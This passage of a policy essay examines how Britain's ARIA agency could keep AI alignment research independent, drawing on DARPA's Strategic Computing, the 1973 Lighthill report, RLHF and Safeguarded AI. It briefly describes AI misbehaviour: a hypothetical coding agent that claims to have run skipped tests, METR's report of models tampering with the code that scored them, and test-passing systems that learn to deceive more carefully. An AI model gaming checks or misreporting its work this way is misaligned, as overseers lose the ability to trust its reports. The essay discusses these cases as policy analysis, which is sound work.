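ETC Group had complained of conflicts of interest because ARIA's board members and senior staff could keep their business interests. That complaint looked stronger six months later, when Matt Clifford, whose term as chair was due to last until 2030, announced on 2 September 2026 that he was joining Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude AI models. Onwurah wrote to the government two days later. Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026) reports that Clifford decided to resign on 6 September, saying he did not want his new role to become a distraction.

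The government had known of the plan for more than a month. McDonald (2026), the science minister whose department now sponsors ARIA, told Onwurah that officials learned of it on 31 July. In August they decided that Clifford could remain chair if he stayed out of decisions that might benefit Anthropic and did not pass it information.

McDonald let him stay under stricter conditions until 6 November while the department looked for a successor. During that time, ARIA could not agree any partnership with Anthropic and had to report to the department every fortnight on how it was applying the safeguards.

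There is no evidence that Clifford favoured Anthropic, and the August safeguards might have worked. But ARIA funds AI safety and cheaper AI computing, and a large AI company has an interest in both. Officials knew about the conflict of interest and judged it manageable, and Clifford left as chair only after the public heard about it. Ministers' right to information from ARIA therefore does not replace public disclosure.

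Fisher told the Lords that ARIA had played no part in the decision and that its chair must not have a conflict that impedes the agency. She was right to separate the two, since ministers choose the chair. The resignation also lets the government pick a chair with different priorities four years early.

### Should a new government be able to change ARIA's research?

"No one at ARIA is an elected official," Ilan Gur told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee in 2025. He meant that ARIA should leave policy to politicians, but the same fact is why some people object to insulating it from political change. If a party won an election after promising to spend less on AI safety and more on treating dementia, voters could reasonably ask why a programme director they had never heard of should be able to ignore the result.

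Ministers sometimes have good reasons to redirect research. A programme may be failing, or another country may have solved the problem, and a scientist who has spent four years on an idea is not always the best person to notice. Other publicly funded researchers already face changing priorities. *Amid funding discord, how will we know if Aria is hitting the right notes?* (Grove, 2026) describes how UKRI's funding streams are being cut back and redirected.

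Onwurah made a related argument in 2021, warning that without a mission ARIA might become directionless or "prey to vanity projects". Solloway replied that "continued chopping and changing" of the mission would make long programmes harder. This was an odd objection to Labour's amendment, because the amendment would have fixed one mission for ten years. It is still a good argument against a minister who wants a new mission every year.

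The best defence of ARIA's independence is that Parliament granted it and can take it away. A government can also reduce ARIA's total budget, so voters still have control over how much it spends, though they have lost some control over which projects get the money. That loss is probably worth accepting for research that may need ten or fifteen years, provided that people can see what the agency does with its freedom.

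### Openness without control

Adding ARIA to the Freedom of Information Act would give the public a right to ask about an alignment programme without giving ministers any new power to change it. DARPA has to answer freedom of information requests, and its managers still choose their projects and design their programmes.

More openness could even protect ARIA from ministers. In 2021 Labour proposed that the Secretary of State report every year to Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee on measures affecting ARIA and national security. The bill committee rejected this by nine votes to six. The business department argued that it might have to issue national-security directions "urgently and privately", for example if a hostile party tried to work with ARIA. This is a good reason not to announce a direction in advance, but the Secretary of State could still report it months later to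 a committee that routinely handles secret information.

ARIA has tried something similar. Its climate-cooling programme has an oversight committee of outside experts with access to all the information about its projects. They reviewed the proposals ARIA planned to fund, and may raise concerns publicly at any time without permission. They cannot stop a project, because Gur feared that a committee with a veto would approve only the safest ideas. A similar committee could warn people if an alignment programme was becoming a capability programme, but ARIA chose to set up this one and does not have to do so for other programmes.

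Publicity can still affect research indirectly. If a newspaper mocked a theorist's private doubts about her failed alignment project, the next programme director might choose something easier to defend. Freedom of information law has exemptions for frank internal discussion and commercial secrets, but public bodies usually have to show that the harm from disclosure outweighs the public interest in it. That harm may be easier to prove for a company's patentable design than for a mathematician's half-finished idea.

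## Who uses the results, and does that user steer the research?

An agency's research can change to suit its expected users even if ministers leave the agency's law, budget and director alone. ARPA-style agencies depend on a transition customer, the organisation that takes over a programme's results once the agency's funding ends. DARPA's programmes usually last three to five years, and DARPA doesn't manufacture anything or equip soldiers itself, so work on a technology usually stops if nobody else pays to finish it.

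The customer can also be civilian. DARPA passed its LUKE prosthetic arm to commercial developers, according to Defense Media Network. But many handovers fail because buyers want a more finished product than research agencies will provide, a gap that Nextgov's *Watchdog* (2015) calls the "valley of death".

### How a customer shapes a programme

A customer can affect the choice of problem before a programme begins. *DARPA's Process for Creating New Programs* (Cheney and Van Atta, 2019) describes how the Air Force's reluctance nearly stopped the stealth aircraft. By the summer of 1975, two companies had credible designs for a plane that radar could barely detect. George Heilmeier, DARPA's director, refused to go ahead without the Air Force's backing. The Air Force saw little value in a stealthy strike aircraft and had other priorities, notably the fighter that became the F-16. Malcolm Currie,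 the Pentagon's research chief, won the Air Force's support by agreeing not to take the money from its existing programmes.

The stealth programme led to the F-117A and a major increase in American military power. The expected user had been wrong about what it needed, and DARPA might have dropped the idea if Currie had been less persistent.

An alignment programme could change more gradually. For example, a manager might want to know when AI agents hide what they are doing. She needs an AI company to adopt her results, so she starts with coding agents that claim to have run tests they skipped, a kind of concealment that already annoys the company's customers. She demonstrates her detector on the company's own product, and her team spends months making the two work together. The company cares most about false alarms and computing costs, so she measures those, although she learns little from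 them about whether the detector would catch a far more capable agent.

The company lets her team study its model only if they keep the details confidential, so other researchers can't check the results. When the public money runs out, the company pays to continue the parts it can use. By then the programme may no longer address her original question, even though each decision was sensible and no minister intervened.

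### What predicts that someone will adopt the results?

In *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2015), GAO, Congress's auditor, tried to determine how often DARPA's technologies reached users. It could not give a reliable figure for the 150 programmes DARPA had successfully completed between fiscal years 2010 and 2014, because DARPA had defined and assessed this transition to users too inconsistently.

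GAO instead examined a random sample of 10 programmes and identified four factors that helped. The two most important were military or commercial demand for the planned technology, and a link to a research area in which DARPA had a sustained interest. Both were generally visible when a programme started. GAO observed the other two factors only later, and one of them was close work with likely adopters. In a review of a different Pentagon scheme, GAO also found that commitment from a military user at the start can help.

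Ten programmes are too few to show how much each factor matters, and GAO didn't sample programmes that DARPA had stopped early. But the finding about demand is plausible, and it gives a manager of alignment research a reason to choose a subject that already has a customer. The finding about sustained interest is more encouraging, because an agency that returns to the same subject for many years may partly make up for the lack of an eager customer at the start.

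GAO criticised DARPA for making transition a "secondary priority". DARPA left the task to its programme managers, gave them little training in it, and did not regularly assess their transition plans when it reviewed programmes. GAO recommended regular assessments, more training and wider sharing of technical data, but the Pentagon implemented none of these.

According to Inside Defense, GAO thought DARPA did not fully accept that transition is a "natural extension of innovation". GAO had good reason to worry that useful technology would go to waste. But DARPA's neglect of transition may also have protected some long-term research, because a manager who has to discuss buyers at every review will probably choose projects that buyers like.

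### Three military customers for machine intelligence

This pull was strong in the Strategic Computing Initiative, DARPA's largest early attempt to build intelligent machines. The agency spent an extra $1 billion on computing through the initiative between 1983 and 1993. In *Strategic Computing*, Roland and Shiman (2002) trace many of the initiative's problems to a disagreement between two men.

Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, wanted to improve computer chips, computer designs and AI, largely in universities. He thought military uses would follow, but that nobody could predict what they would be or when they would arrive. Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, wanted to name the uses first. He had sounded out members of Congress and their aides, who told him he would need a clear, hard-hitting proposal to get $600 million or more in new money. Good Science Project's *The Autonomous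 Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management* says Cooper could sell the programme in Washington in large part because he was willing to specify applications.

Kahn's first proposal, in September 1982, listed 16 AI topics. He expected only one or two military applications to get far within six years. A year later, while Kahn was in hospital, Cooper asked a new recruit, Lynn Conway, to rewrite the plan. The new version, DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983), promised to apply the technology to "critical problems in defense". It had three military applications and only four AI topics. DARPA expected each application to drive progress in a particular field:

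| Application | Intended user | AI field it would drive |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous land vehicle | Army | Vision |
| Pilot's associate, a computer assistant in the cockpit | Air Force | Speech |
| Battle management | Navy | Natural language |

*Computer technology*, a review of Roland and Shiman's book in Issues in Science and Technology, matches the applications with the services. All three applications were also supposed to drive the fourth topic, expert systems, which are programs that imitate a human specialist by applying many rules.

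The planners worked backwards from a mission. They wanted the land vehicle to cross 50 kilometres of country at up to 60 kilometres an hour, look at a target and report back. They estimated that it would need an expert system applying 7,000 rules a second, when existing systems managed 50 to 100. That determined how fast the computers had to be, and therefore what the chips had to do. Kahn had wanted to start with better chips and let them lead to uses that nobody had thought of yet.

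The armed forces had not asked for any of this. Roland and Shiman write that Cooper invented the applications, and that neither he nor Kahn listened very carefully to what the services wanted. Research can therefore be steered toward uses that appear in a budget proposal but that the intended user did not request.

### A kilometre of road in Colorado

The land vehicle became the programme's showcase. Martin Marietta, an aerospace company, built it, while universities and other companies were to supply better vision software. But DARPA signed the vision contracts late. MIT got its contract in August 1985, almost two years after DARPA announced the programme, and three other teams waited until 1986.

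Meanwhile, DARPA had brought the first demonstration forward by six months, to May 1985. Roland and Shiman suspect it wanted something to show at congressional budget hearings. Martin Marietta could not risk experimental technology on that schedule, so it bought most of the parts off the shelf. The vehicle drove 1,016 metres along a paved road in just under 18 minutes, a slow walking pace. DARPA claimed this was 100 times faster than any earlier autonomous vehicle. The rules let the vehicle drive blind for up to a quarter of the distance if its vision failed.

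The vehicle passed a harder test that November, and DARPA then added another demonstration to each year's schedule. The project was meant to combine new technologies, give researchers a vehicle for experiments, and meet its public milestones. Under the heading "The Tyranny of the Demonstration", Roland and Shiman report that the milestones came to dominate.

Some experts had seen the risk. Frederick Brooks, who had led software development for one of IBM's most important computers, sat on a Pentagon panel that reviewed the plan. He feared "wasting a generation of our brightest young scientists" on problems that were not ready to be solved. He recommended powerful small computers, which companies were already starting to produce. Roland and Shiman think these computers were an important development that Strategic Computing neither anticipated nor led.

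The programme never produced the intelligent machines DARPA wanted. DARPA dropped the weaker parts and continued the stronger ones, reorganised as "high performance computing". The programme did have some remarkable technical successes, and universities and companies formed working relationships at the land vehicle's workshops that often outlasted it.

The three applications may not have contributed much to the failure. *ARPA and SCI*, a review of the book, suggests that many of the goals were set too early, in which case Kahn's version would probably have failed too. The applications more clearly affected what people worked on. They helped cut the list of AI topics from 16 to four, and they tied the land vehicle's engineers to a schedule of public tests.

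### What would the users of alignment research want?

AI companies are the most obvious users of alignment research, since they train the systems it aims to make safe. They would want agents that follow instructions reliably, monitoring that costs little to run, and tests that find embarrassing faults before release. They would have less use for a method that makes a product slower, or for evidence that they should not release it.

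Companies may also undervalue results that help their competitors equally. Cooper and Kahn found little enthusiasm when they toured American computer companies in the early 1980s. Roland and Shiman explain that industry tends to want marketable results in three to five years, and leaves government and universities to fund research that benefits everyone. This is only a tendency, since some AI companies do employ people to study longer-term dangers.

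ARIA already expects its programmes to find users. Kathleen Fisher wrote in 2026 that ARIA designs each one "with translation in mind", so that industry, government or investors can take over the results. ARIA is recruiting a Chief Translation Officer, and its board now gets more detail on the "value-generating milestones" of every programme. One of ARIA's nine activation partners, Fifty Years, has supported 86 scientists and engineers, who have formed 26 companies and raised over £7.5 million.

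Those numbers are easy to collect, but an alignment theorist might produce an important result without starting a company. ARIA's Scaling Trust programme aims to let AI agents acting for people negotiate securely and check each other's claims. A business that wants its agents to buy supplies would have an obvious use for that, but it might be less interested in whether the agents share its aims, as long as they buy what it ordered. However, ARIA's list of users includes government, and in July 2025 ARIA signed a collaboration agreement with Britain's AI institute, which could give its safety research a customer that does not sell AI.

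Defence and intelligence bodies would want systems that obey orders, resist hackers and keep working when an enemy tries to fool them, but they probably wouldn't want research into whether to build them at all. During DARPA's Strategic Computing programme, Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility asked who would write a robot tank's rules of engagement and how it would recognise women and children in its path, while the 1985 demonstrations of the programme's land vehicle tested whether it could follow a road.

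These customers also bring secrecy. An intelligence agency that learned how to make a foreign AI system misbehave might prefer to exploit the flaw instead of telling the developer. Universities could lose their part in the research, as they did when DARPA's classified computing programmes grew after 2001. A body with urgent duties would also press for tools it could use within months, as the Department of Homeland Security did with HSARPA.

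Regulators would want clear thresholds, tests that work on any company's system, and evidence that would survive a challenge in court. They would also want ways to inspect a model without relying on its developer's word. But they don't train AI systems, so they might neglect research on how to build safer ones. They would have little use for a theory that didn't yet lead to a test, or for research on dangers outside their legal powers.

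### Research that nobody adopts

Keeping users away from the research would be a mistake. If researchers discover how to make AI agents honest but no developer uses the method, the agents will be no more honest than before. Developers might not adopt a method that doubles the cost of running a system, even if it wins academic prizes. Alignment researchers therefore need to know what developers can afford and what their systems are like.

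Practical tests can also reveal mistakes that laboratory tests would miss. The University of Maryland's first road-following program for the land vehicle worked well enough in the laboratory, but on the road it sometimes calculated that the road had folded back underneath itself. Its replacement worked only on flat ground, and the next one could not handle curves. The vision system also had trouble with shadows, patches of fresh asphalt, and dirt that heavy vehicles had tracked onto the road. An alignment method that works on a small model in a university could fail just as badly on an agent with access to a company's email.

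But a user can help test a method without choosing the research question. Kahn objected to fixing military applications, with dates, before anyone knew what the research would find, but not to the applications themselves. Roland and Shiman point to a related weakness in the 1983 plan, which required managers to start designing the applications before the new technology existed. The managers might then have to fall back on technology that was already available.

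How much a user should steer the research probably depends on the research. A tool for monitoring today's AI agents should have a user from the beginning, because it is worthless if it doesn't fit that user's systems. For a theory of how AI systems acquire goals, an early user could do more harm than good, because no company could say what it wanted from the theory until part of it existed.

### Would a regulator, or several users, pull differently?

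A regulator can use research itself and also create demand for it among companies. If the law required companies to show that their AI agents do not deceive users, some would pay for research on how to show it. This could support work that has no commercial value today. But companies would want to pass the regulator's test as cheaply as possible, and a system that passes a test for deception may only have learned to deceive more carefully. The regulator would therefore have to keep paying for research on better tests.

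Relying on a regulator also exposes the research to politics again. Ministers who cannot interfere with an agency's research could change what the regulator asks for, and the researchers might follow. As a customer, the US testing centre would have different priorities from those it had before 2025, because it now has to guard against "burdensome" foreign rules on American technology.

Having several users would make a programme less dependent on any one of them, but would not necessarily broaden the research. In 1983 a group of American companies opened MCC, the research consortium that Craig Fields later joined. Members paid to join, then funded the programmes that interested them. Those that funded a programme got exclusive use of its patents for three years. A question that interested no single member would therefore get no money, even if it mattered to the whole industry. Strategic Computing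 had three intended users but ended up with fewer AI topics than Kahn had wanted.

Companies sometimes pay for basic research together. In 1982, forty American firms founded the Semiconductor Research Corporation to fund university research on chips, though Roland and Shiman say it handed out comparatively little money.

Shared equipment may be a better way to serve several users. Students in Lynn Conway's course at MIT designed their own chips, sent the designs electronically to be made, and received the finished chips within weeks. In 1979 DARPA began paying for a similar service, which let researchers try out designs without first interesting a chip company in them. An alignment agency could similarly run a facility where academics, companies and regulators test their own ideas on advanced AI systems. Each user could pursue its own questions without setting everyone else's, but the agency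 would probably have to keep paying for the facility, since each user would benefit even if someone else paid.

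## Would distance from ministers have saved British AI research in 1973?

Distance from ministers probably wouldn't have saved British AI research, because the field already had it. Its main public funder was the Science Research Council (SRC), whose boards of scientists decided which university projects to support. In 1971 the SRC's chairman, Brian Flowers, asked the mathematician James Lighthill for an outside view of AI. Nothing suggests that a minister asked for Lighthill's report, which came out in early 1973 and hurt the field's reputation in Britain for about ten years.

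### Why the SRC wanted a report

Edinburgh was then one of the world's few centres of AI research. Donald Michie started a small group there in 1963. In 1966 he, Richard Gregory and Christopher Longuet-Higgins formed a department with a large SRC grant, as Williams, Galanos and Yang explain in *A Short History of the Early Years of Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh* (2024). Michie wanted to build intelligent robots, while his partners wanted to use computers to study the human mind. They fell out, and Gregory left in 1970. Jim Howe, who took over Gregory's group, writes in *Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh University* (2007) that the SRC invited Lighthill to review the field because it had heard about the discord.

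Money was also a factor. The *Lighthill Report* (1973) says the SRC was receiving more and more applications for AI research. Edinburgh was also pressing for a DEC-10, the American computer that most US researchers used.

Lighthill's report was less independent than it looked. *What is science for?* (Agar, 2020) draws on Lighthill's papers and finds that the SRC had given Lighthill a preliminary steer. The Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) calls it "quite a strong steer". But Agar also shows that Lighthill, a former director of the Royal Aircraft Establishment, had believed throughout his career that the best research stays close to practical problems. He might well have reached the same conclusions without the steer.

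Lighthill had never worked on AI. He spent about two months reading and talking to researchers, and charged the SRC £491.40 for 39 days' work.

### The bridge that failed

Lighthill sorted AI research into three categories:

| Category | Aim | Lighthill's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A: advanced automation | Machines that replace people at particular tasks, such as reading print or working out chemical structures | Respectable progress, but less than researchers had hoped |
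| B: building robots | Machines that mimic human abilities, such as stacking blocks or playing chess, without doing a useful job | Slow and discouraging |
| C: computer-based study of the central nervous system | Models of how people and animals see, remember or use language | Respectable progress, mostly of use to psychologists |

The B also stood for "bridge". Lighthill thought the main justification for building robots was the ideas it gave to automation and to the study of the brain. If it gave them few, AI was not really one field, and automation researchers belonged with engineers, while people who modelled the brain belonged with psychologists and biologists.

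He blamed the failure largely on the "combinatorial explosion". A program that considers ten possible moves at each step has to compare ten billion sequences to plan ten steps ahead, so faster computers help only a little. Programs worked when people gave them a lot of knowledge about one narrow subject. The best chess programs played like good county-club amateurs, and their method of evaluating positions came entirely from human experience.

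Lighthill made an exception for Terry Winograd's program, which could hold a conversation about toy blocks on a table. He admired it, but pointed out that it needed a large computer to talk slowly about a very small world. He predicted that AI would gradually split up over the next 25 years.

This was a reasonable reading of the evidence in 1972. Its weak point is the assumption that research on general intelligence is justified only if it helps two other fields.

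### The replies

The SRC published several replies in the same volume. Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex, attacked that assumption. He wanted the B to stand for "basic" research, with its own aim of finding out what kinds of mechanism can produce intelligent behaviour. John McCarthy of Stanford, a founder of the field, made a similar objection in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*. If AI researchers took the three categories seriously, he wrote, most of them would "lose intellectual contact with Lighthill immediately".

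Michie complained that Lighthill was unqualified, had worked too fast and had consulted too few experts, especially abroad. The last complaint seems a little unfair, since Lighthill listed McCarthy, Winograd and Marvin Minsky of MIT among the people who had helped him. Michie was also partly responsible for Lighthill's division of the field, which he disliked. In a 1965 report for the SRC, Michie had drawn computing research as a dumbbell, with automation at one end, the study of the brain at the other and a question mark on the bridge between them. Agar thinks Lighthill must have taken his categories from Michie's report, directly or indirectly.

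Other experts largely sided with Lighthill, including Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist. Longuet-Higgins, still Michie's colleague at Edinburgh, also thought AI's main value lay in explaining human thought. He objected only that Lighthill cared more about the brain's hardware than its software. A funder reading these replies would have learned that AI researchers disagreed about the purpose of their field.

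Americans wrote to Flowers in support of Michie. Eleven researchers from Stanford, MIT and other institutions signed one letter in May 1973. That December, another correspondent suggested that research on robots could have a practical use in a vehicle that NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory was planning for Mars.

In June 1973 the BBC filmed a debate at the Royal Institution in London between Lighthill and three critics, Michie, Gregory and McCarthy. McCarthy described one exchange in a message preserved by SAILDART (1990), an archive of files from Stanford's AI laboratory. He had pointed out that physicists still didn't fully understand turbulence after studying it for 100 years. Lighthill, an expert on fluids, replied that it was time to give up on turbulence. The BBC left this out, and McCarthy was recalling it 17 years later, so the wording may be wrong. If the story is true, Lighthill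 took the same view of his own field as he did of AI, and few people would want him to decide which long-term research should continue.

### What did Britain actually cut?

Lighthill's published report supports further work on automation and the brain, contains no costed recommendations, and leaves decisions on projects to the SRC's usual committees. It doesn't call for a virtual halt to AI research in Britain, although popular histories sometimes claim that Lighthill did. However, he removed all his specific comments on British research before publication, so the SRC may have received blunter advice.

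It is much harder to say how much money researchers lost. Neither Howe nor Williams and colleagues give a figure for cuts in SRC grants, at Edinburgh or anywhere else, though they do describe what happened to Edinburgh's staff and departments.

In 1974 a university committee recommended that Edinburgh continue its AI research, but in a single new department. Michie got a separate unit, and Longuet-Higgins moved to Sussex, the other main British centre. By 1979 the new department had only four academic staff. But two of the researchers who had left it, Rod Burstall and Gordon Plotkin, stayed at the university, moving to its computer science department that year. Neither history gives the number of staff in 1973, so we can't calculate the fall.

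The university, not the SRC, made these changes, and it had its own reasons. Its previous reorganisation had failed to end the feud. Other departments also resented AI researchers for attracting publicity while teaching little, according to a 1982 study by James Fleck that Agar quotes.

Robot-building at Edinburgh continued after the report came out. Freddy II, a robot that could pick out the parts of a toy from a heap and assemble them, ran until 1976. The new department also began teaching undergraduates, which probably gave the university a reason to keep it even without research grants.

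Lighthill's report may have done more damage through its reputation than through its contents. In *Lighthill 17 years on*, Lam (1990) recalls being a civil servant on a board that considered research proposals. When members had no view of their own, they were glad if someone expressed a strong one, and the whole board tended to adopt it. Lam thinks the report had the same effect on British science, particularly on the majority who hadn't read it. Lighthill had refused to write a summary because he thought the report would be useful only to people who read it all.

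AI didn't collapse everywhere, either. The historian Thomas Haigh argues in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, published in Communications of the ACM, that the number of AI researchers grew steadily during the 1970s. According to a summary of his interview with the podcast network TWiT, conference attendance grew too, and the shortage of money mainly affected a few elite American laboratories. This is good evidence against a worldwide collapse, but it doesn't show that British researchers were doing well. Williams and colleagues call the years after the report "a lean time for AI in the UK".

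### Was it part of a wider push for useful research?

In November 1971 Lord Rothschild, who ran the government's policy think tank, published a report arguing that state-funded applied research should have a customer. The customer, usually a government department, would decide what it wanted and pay a contractor to do it. Rothschild's customer commissions the research at the start, whereas DARPA's transition customers take over results at the end. He wanted to move money from the research councils for medicine, agriculture and the environment to government departments. Many scientists saw this as an attack on their right to run their own affairs.

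Lighthill's report doesn't seem to have been an application of Rothschild's principle to AI, although both men distrusted research with no clear use. Flowers was already writing to Lighthill in September 1971, two months before Rothschild's report came out, and Lighthill had been promoting useful mathematics since at least the early 1960s. Rothschild also didn't propose taking money from the SRC.

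The row probably affected how the SRC handled the report. Lighthill wrote in July 1972 that scientists' ability to make wise decisions together on research policy was "publicly regarded as being on trial". He doesn't name Rothschild, but he was very likely referring to the row. A council that feared losing power to ministers had good reason to show that it could be tough on weak research. Distance from ministers may therefore have made the SRC a little harsher, because it had to keep justifying its independence.

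Lighthill also thought AI should face more open argument in Britain than in the United States. He wrote that scientists funded by a military agency such as ARPA tended to hide their disagreements in the hope of getting more money for everyone. He thought a poorer country couldn't afford this. Several British researchers had told him that they wanted their field to stay civilian, so it had no military backers to defend it either.

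### How the money came back

Ten years later the SRC's successor changed its mind. Companies had begun to find expert systems useful. Japan had also announced its Fifth Generation project to build more intelligent computers, and Britain didn't want to fall behind.

In October 1982 Needham, who had agreed with Lighthill in 1973, co-wrote a new report on British AI that recommended a "significant upgrading" of Edinburgh's staff and facilities. Agar quotes a letter from the following month in which Lighthill claimed that the changes after his own report had "greatly helped AI work at Edinburgh to flourish" as Michie moved to the sidelines. Lighthill had an obvious interest in saying so, but the smaller department had done some excellent research, including a widely used version of the programming language Prolog.

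In 1983 the government launched the Alvey Programme, which paid for joint projects between companies and universities. Edinburgh's AI department grew from four academic staff to 15. According to Howe, Edinburgh's Prolog had strongly influenced the Japanese project that prompted Alvey. So Britain began spending heavily on AI again partly because Japan had seen the value of research done in Edinburgh when funding was scarce.

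Funding returned because AI looked useful to industry. An alignment programme that lost its funding might regain it only by working on whatever companies wanted.

### Would a programme manager have done better?

If a programme manager with her own budget, as at DARPA, had controlled the money for British AI in 1973, she could have read Lighthill's report, accepted his point about narrow subjects and still paid for Freddy II. She wouldn't have had to persuade a committee whose members knew little about AI except that an eminent mathematician had criticised it. If Lam is right about how committees behave, this would have been a real advantage.

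But much would have depended on who held the job. Michie would have protected the robot research, but Longuet-Higgins might have struggled to get a grant. Under Needham, robot research might have ended sooner than it did. Someone who decides alone is free of the pressure to agree with everyone else, but has no colleagues who might stop a mistake.

The lean years also lasted about a decade, so even a manager who served for five years would have needed a like-minded successor. The agency's director would have chosen that successor after hearing the same criticism. No manager could have stopped Edinburgh from reorganising its departments or leaving posts empty.

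ARPA's experience suggests a modest benefit, since its main university AI centres kept most of their funding through similar criticism in the 1970s. But ARPA's AI researchers could at least claim to be helping the armed forces, and ARPA was far richer than the SRC, so it's hard to separate the effect of its managers from that of its money.

A sceptical expert may also be right. In 1990, Lam thought Lighthill had got more right than wrong. Lighthill was right about reading print, for instance, but too gloomy about machine translation, and he did not foresee that engineers would build useful systems modelled loosely on networks of nerve cells. Any funder needs a way to stop research that isn't working, and outside criticism is one of the better ways.

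Lighthill's time horizon is a more serious problem for long-term research. He rightly thought it unrealistic to expect general-purpose systems that could learn and handle a large body of knowledge in the twentieth century. But he also refused to let possible developments after the twentieth century influence decisions in 1972, and systems of roughly that kind arrived in the decades after 2000.

An expert could make the same kind of argument against alignment research. She might praise tools for monitoring today's AI agents and experiments on today's models, but conclude that the general theory meant to connect them had produced very little in ten years. Even if she were right on every point, the theory might still be needed in year 20. A programme director at ARIA could disagree and keep funding the theory. But if the expert convinced ARIA's chief executive, the programme could end without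 any minister's involvement.

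## Can an alignment programme drift toward capability with no political pressure?

An alignment programme can drift toward capability without political pressure, because some alignment research also makes AI systems more useful, and the people who run the programme may come to favour that research. ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme shows how hard such drift is to judge from outside. In less than a year, ARIA cancelled an £18 million award, moved the money to software tools and chose cybersecurity as their first use. Nothing suggests that a minister asked for any of these changes.

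### How an alignment method became a product

The best-known case is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) addressed a safety problem. People often can't write down exactly what they want from an AI system, and a system that pursues a badly written goal may do something harmful.

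The researchers showed people pairs of short video clips of a simulated robot and asked which behaviour was better. One program learned to predict these choices, and a second learned to control the robot in ways the first scored highly. The robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human work, although nobody had defined a backflip in code.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the idea to OpenAI's language model GPT-3 in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback*. GPT-3 had learned to continue text from the internet, so it often ignored what a user had asked for. They changed this in three steps:

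1. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to sample requests, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them.
2. The model wrote several answers to each new request. The contractors ranked the answers, and a second model learned to predict their rankings.
3. GPT-3 practised writing answers that the second model scored highly.

People preferred the answers of the new model, InstructGPT, to those of the original GPT-3, even when InstructGPT had 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns) and GPT-3 had 175 billion. InstructGPT also made things up about half as often when answering from a supplied text. It did worse on some standard language tests, which the researchers called an "alignment tax", but they recovered most of the loss by mixing ordinary text back into the training.

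In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had trained partly with a method from alignment research. ChatGPT became hugely popular and drew a great deal of money into AI.

For this reason, some people in AI safety think the method did more harm than good. Christiano disagreed in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023), arguing that companies would soon have found other ways to make language models useful, and that researchers needed to get simple methods working before they could study the harder cases. He is defending his own work, but his point about companies is plausible, since the first of the three steps above helps a good deal without reinforcement learning.

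Suppose a public agency had funded the 2017 research. By 2023 its programme manager would have had a famous success and several companies eager for more. She could have paid for better chatbots, which would have produced results every few months, and she could honestly have called that work alignment research. Or she could have funded research into what happens when an AI system's answers are too difficult for people to judge, which matters more for safety but might have produced nothing before her term ended.

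### Do safety tests mostly measure capability?

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues looked for this problem in the safety tests that researchers use. They collected the scores of dozens of language models on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, then combined each model's scores into one capability score, using a statistical method that finds the single scale on which the models differ most. They then checked whether the models that ranked highest on capability also ranked highest on each safety test.

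Ranking models by their scores on safety tests often gave much the same order as ranking them by general capability. The rank correlation was around 80% for tests of truthfulness, moral judgement and conversational ability (100% would mean identical rankings). A research team could therefore report progress on "safety" when it had only built a more capable model. Other tests did not show this pattern. For example, more capable models did worse on a test of knowledge that could help someone make weapons, where knowing less counts as safer.

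The study covers models that existed by 2024, and it evaluates tests, not research methods. A high correlation doesn't prove that research on truthfulness makes models more capable, because larger models may do better at both. It also doesn't make truthfulness worthless to users. The finding is most useful to a funder choosing how to judge a programme, because a team can raise a score closely tied to capability without learning anything about safety.

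Later work suggests that improving a model's safety can also reduce its capability, and that greater capability does not always make a model safer. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found that when models that reason at length before answering were trained to refuse harmful requests, they became safer but worse at reasoning. In June 2025 METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* that some of the most capable models cheated on its programming tasks, for example by tampering with the code that scored their work. Greater capability had not stopped the cheating and may have made it cleverer.

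Both results are consistent with Ren and colleagues' finding that scores on some safety tests don't track capability, and they count against the idea that better models will automatically be safer.

### The case for useful safety research

Defenders of useful alignment research reply that a safety method protects nobody unless companies adopt it. RLHF spread quickly because it improved the product, and it also made models less likely to invent facts or write abusive text.

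This is a strong argument for caring about a safety method's drawbacks, but it doesn't show that the method has to improve the product. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes filters that block attempts to get dangerous information from Anthropic's models. The filters used about 24% more computing power and made the model refuse slightly more harmless requests. Anthropic still introduced filters of this kind that year. Companies will evidently accept a slightly worse product when the danger is serious enough, so a public agency can fund safety methods that have this effect.

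### What Safeguarded AI first set out to do

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, which has a budget of £59 million, began with an idea that was hard to mistake for ordinary product development. Its founding plan, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), argued that testing could never show that a powerful AI system was safe. Testers can ask only a limited number of questions, so they may find some faults but can't rule out those that other questions would reveal.

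David Dalrymple, the programme's first director, wanted a mathematical guarantee instead. For every starting condition C in a large set I, the probability of an unsafe outcome should be at most some small number p:

P(unsafe outcome | C) ≤ p, for every C in I

One of his examples sets the limit at one in 10,000, counting only people whom the AI system would harm but who would be unharmed if it did nothing.

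He called the arrangement that would enforce this a "gatekeeper". For an AI system that balances supply and demand on a power grid, it would work roughly like this:

1. Engineers and AI assistants build a mathematical model of the grid, including storms and failing power stations. People check every change to it.
2. They define what counts as unsafe, such as a blackout, and agree how small the risk must be.
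3. Researchers train an AI system to run the grid, in a way that makes its behaviour easier to prove things about.
4. Another AI system searches for a proof that the risk stays below the limit.
5. A small, simple program checks the proof. If it passes, the operator may use the system.

Nobody has to trust the AI system that wrote the proof, because proofs are easy to check even when they are hard to find. The weak point is the model of the grid. If the engineers forget that a flood can knock out two substations at once, the power may fail even if the proof is correct.

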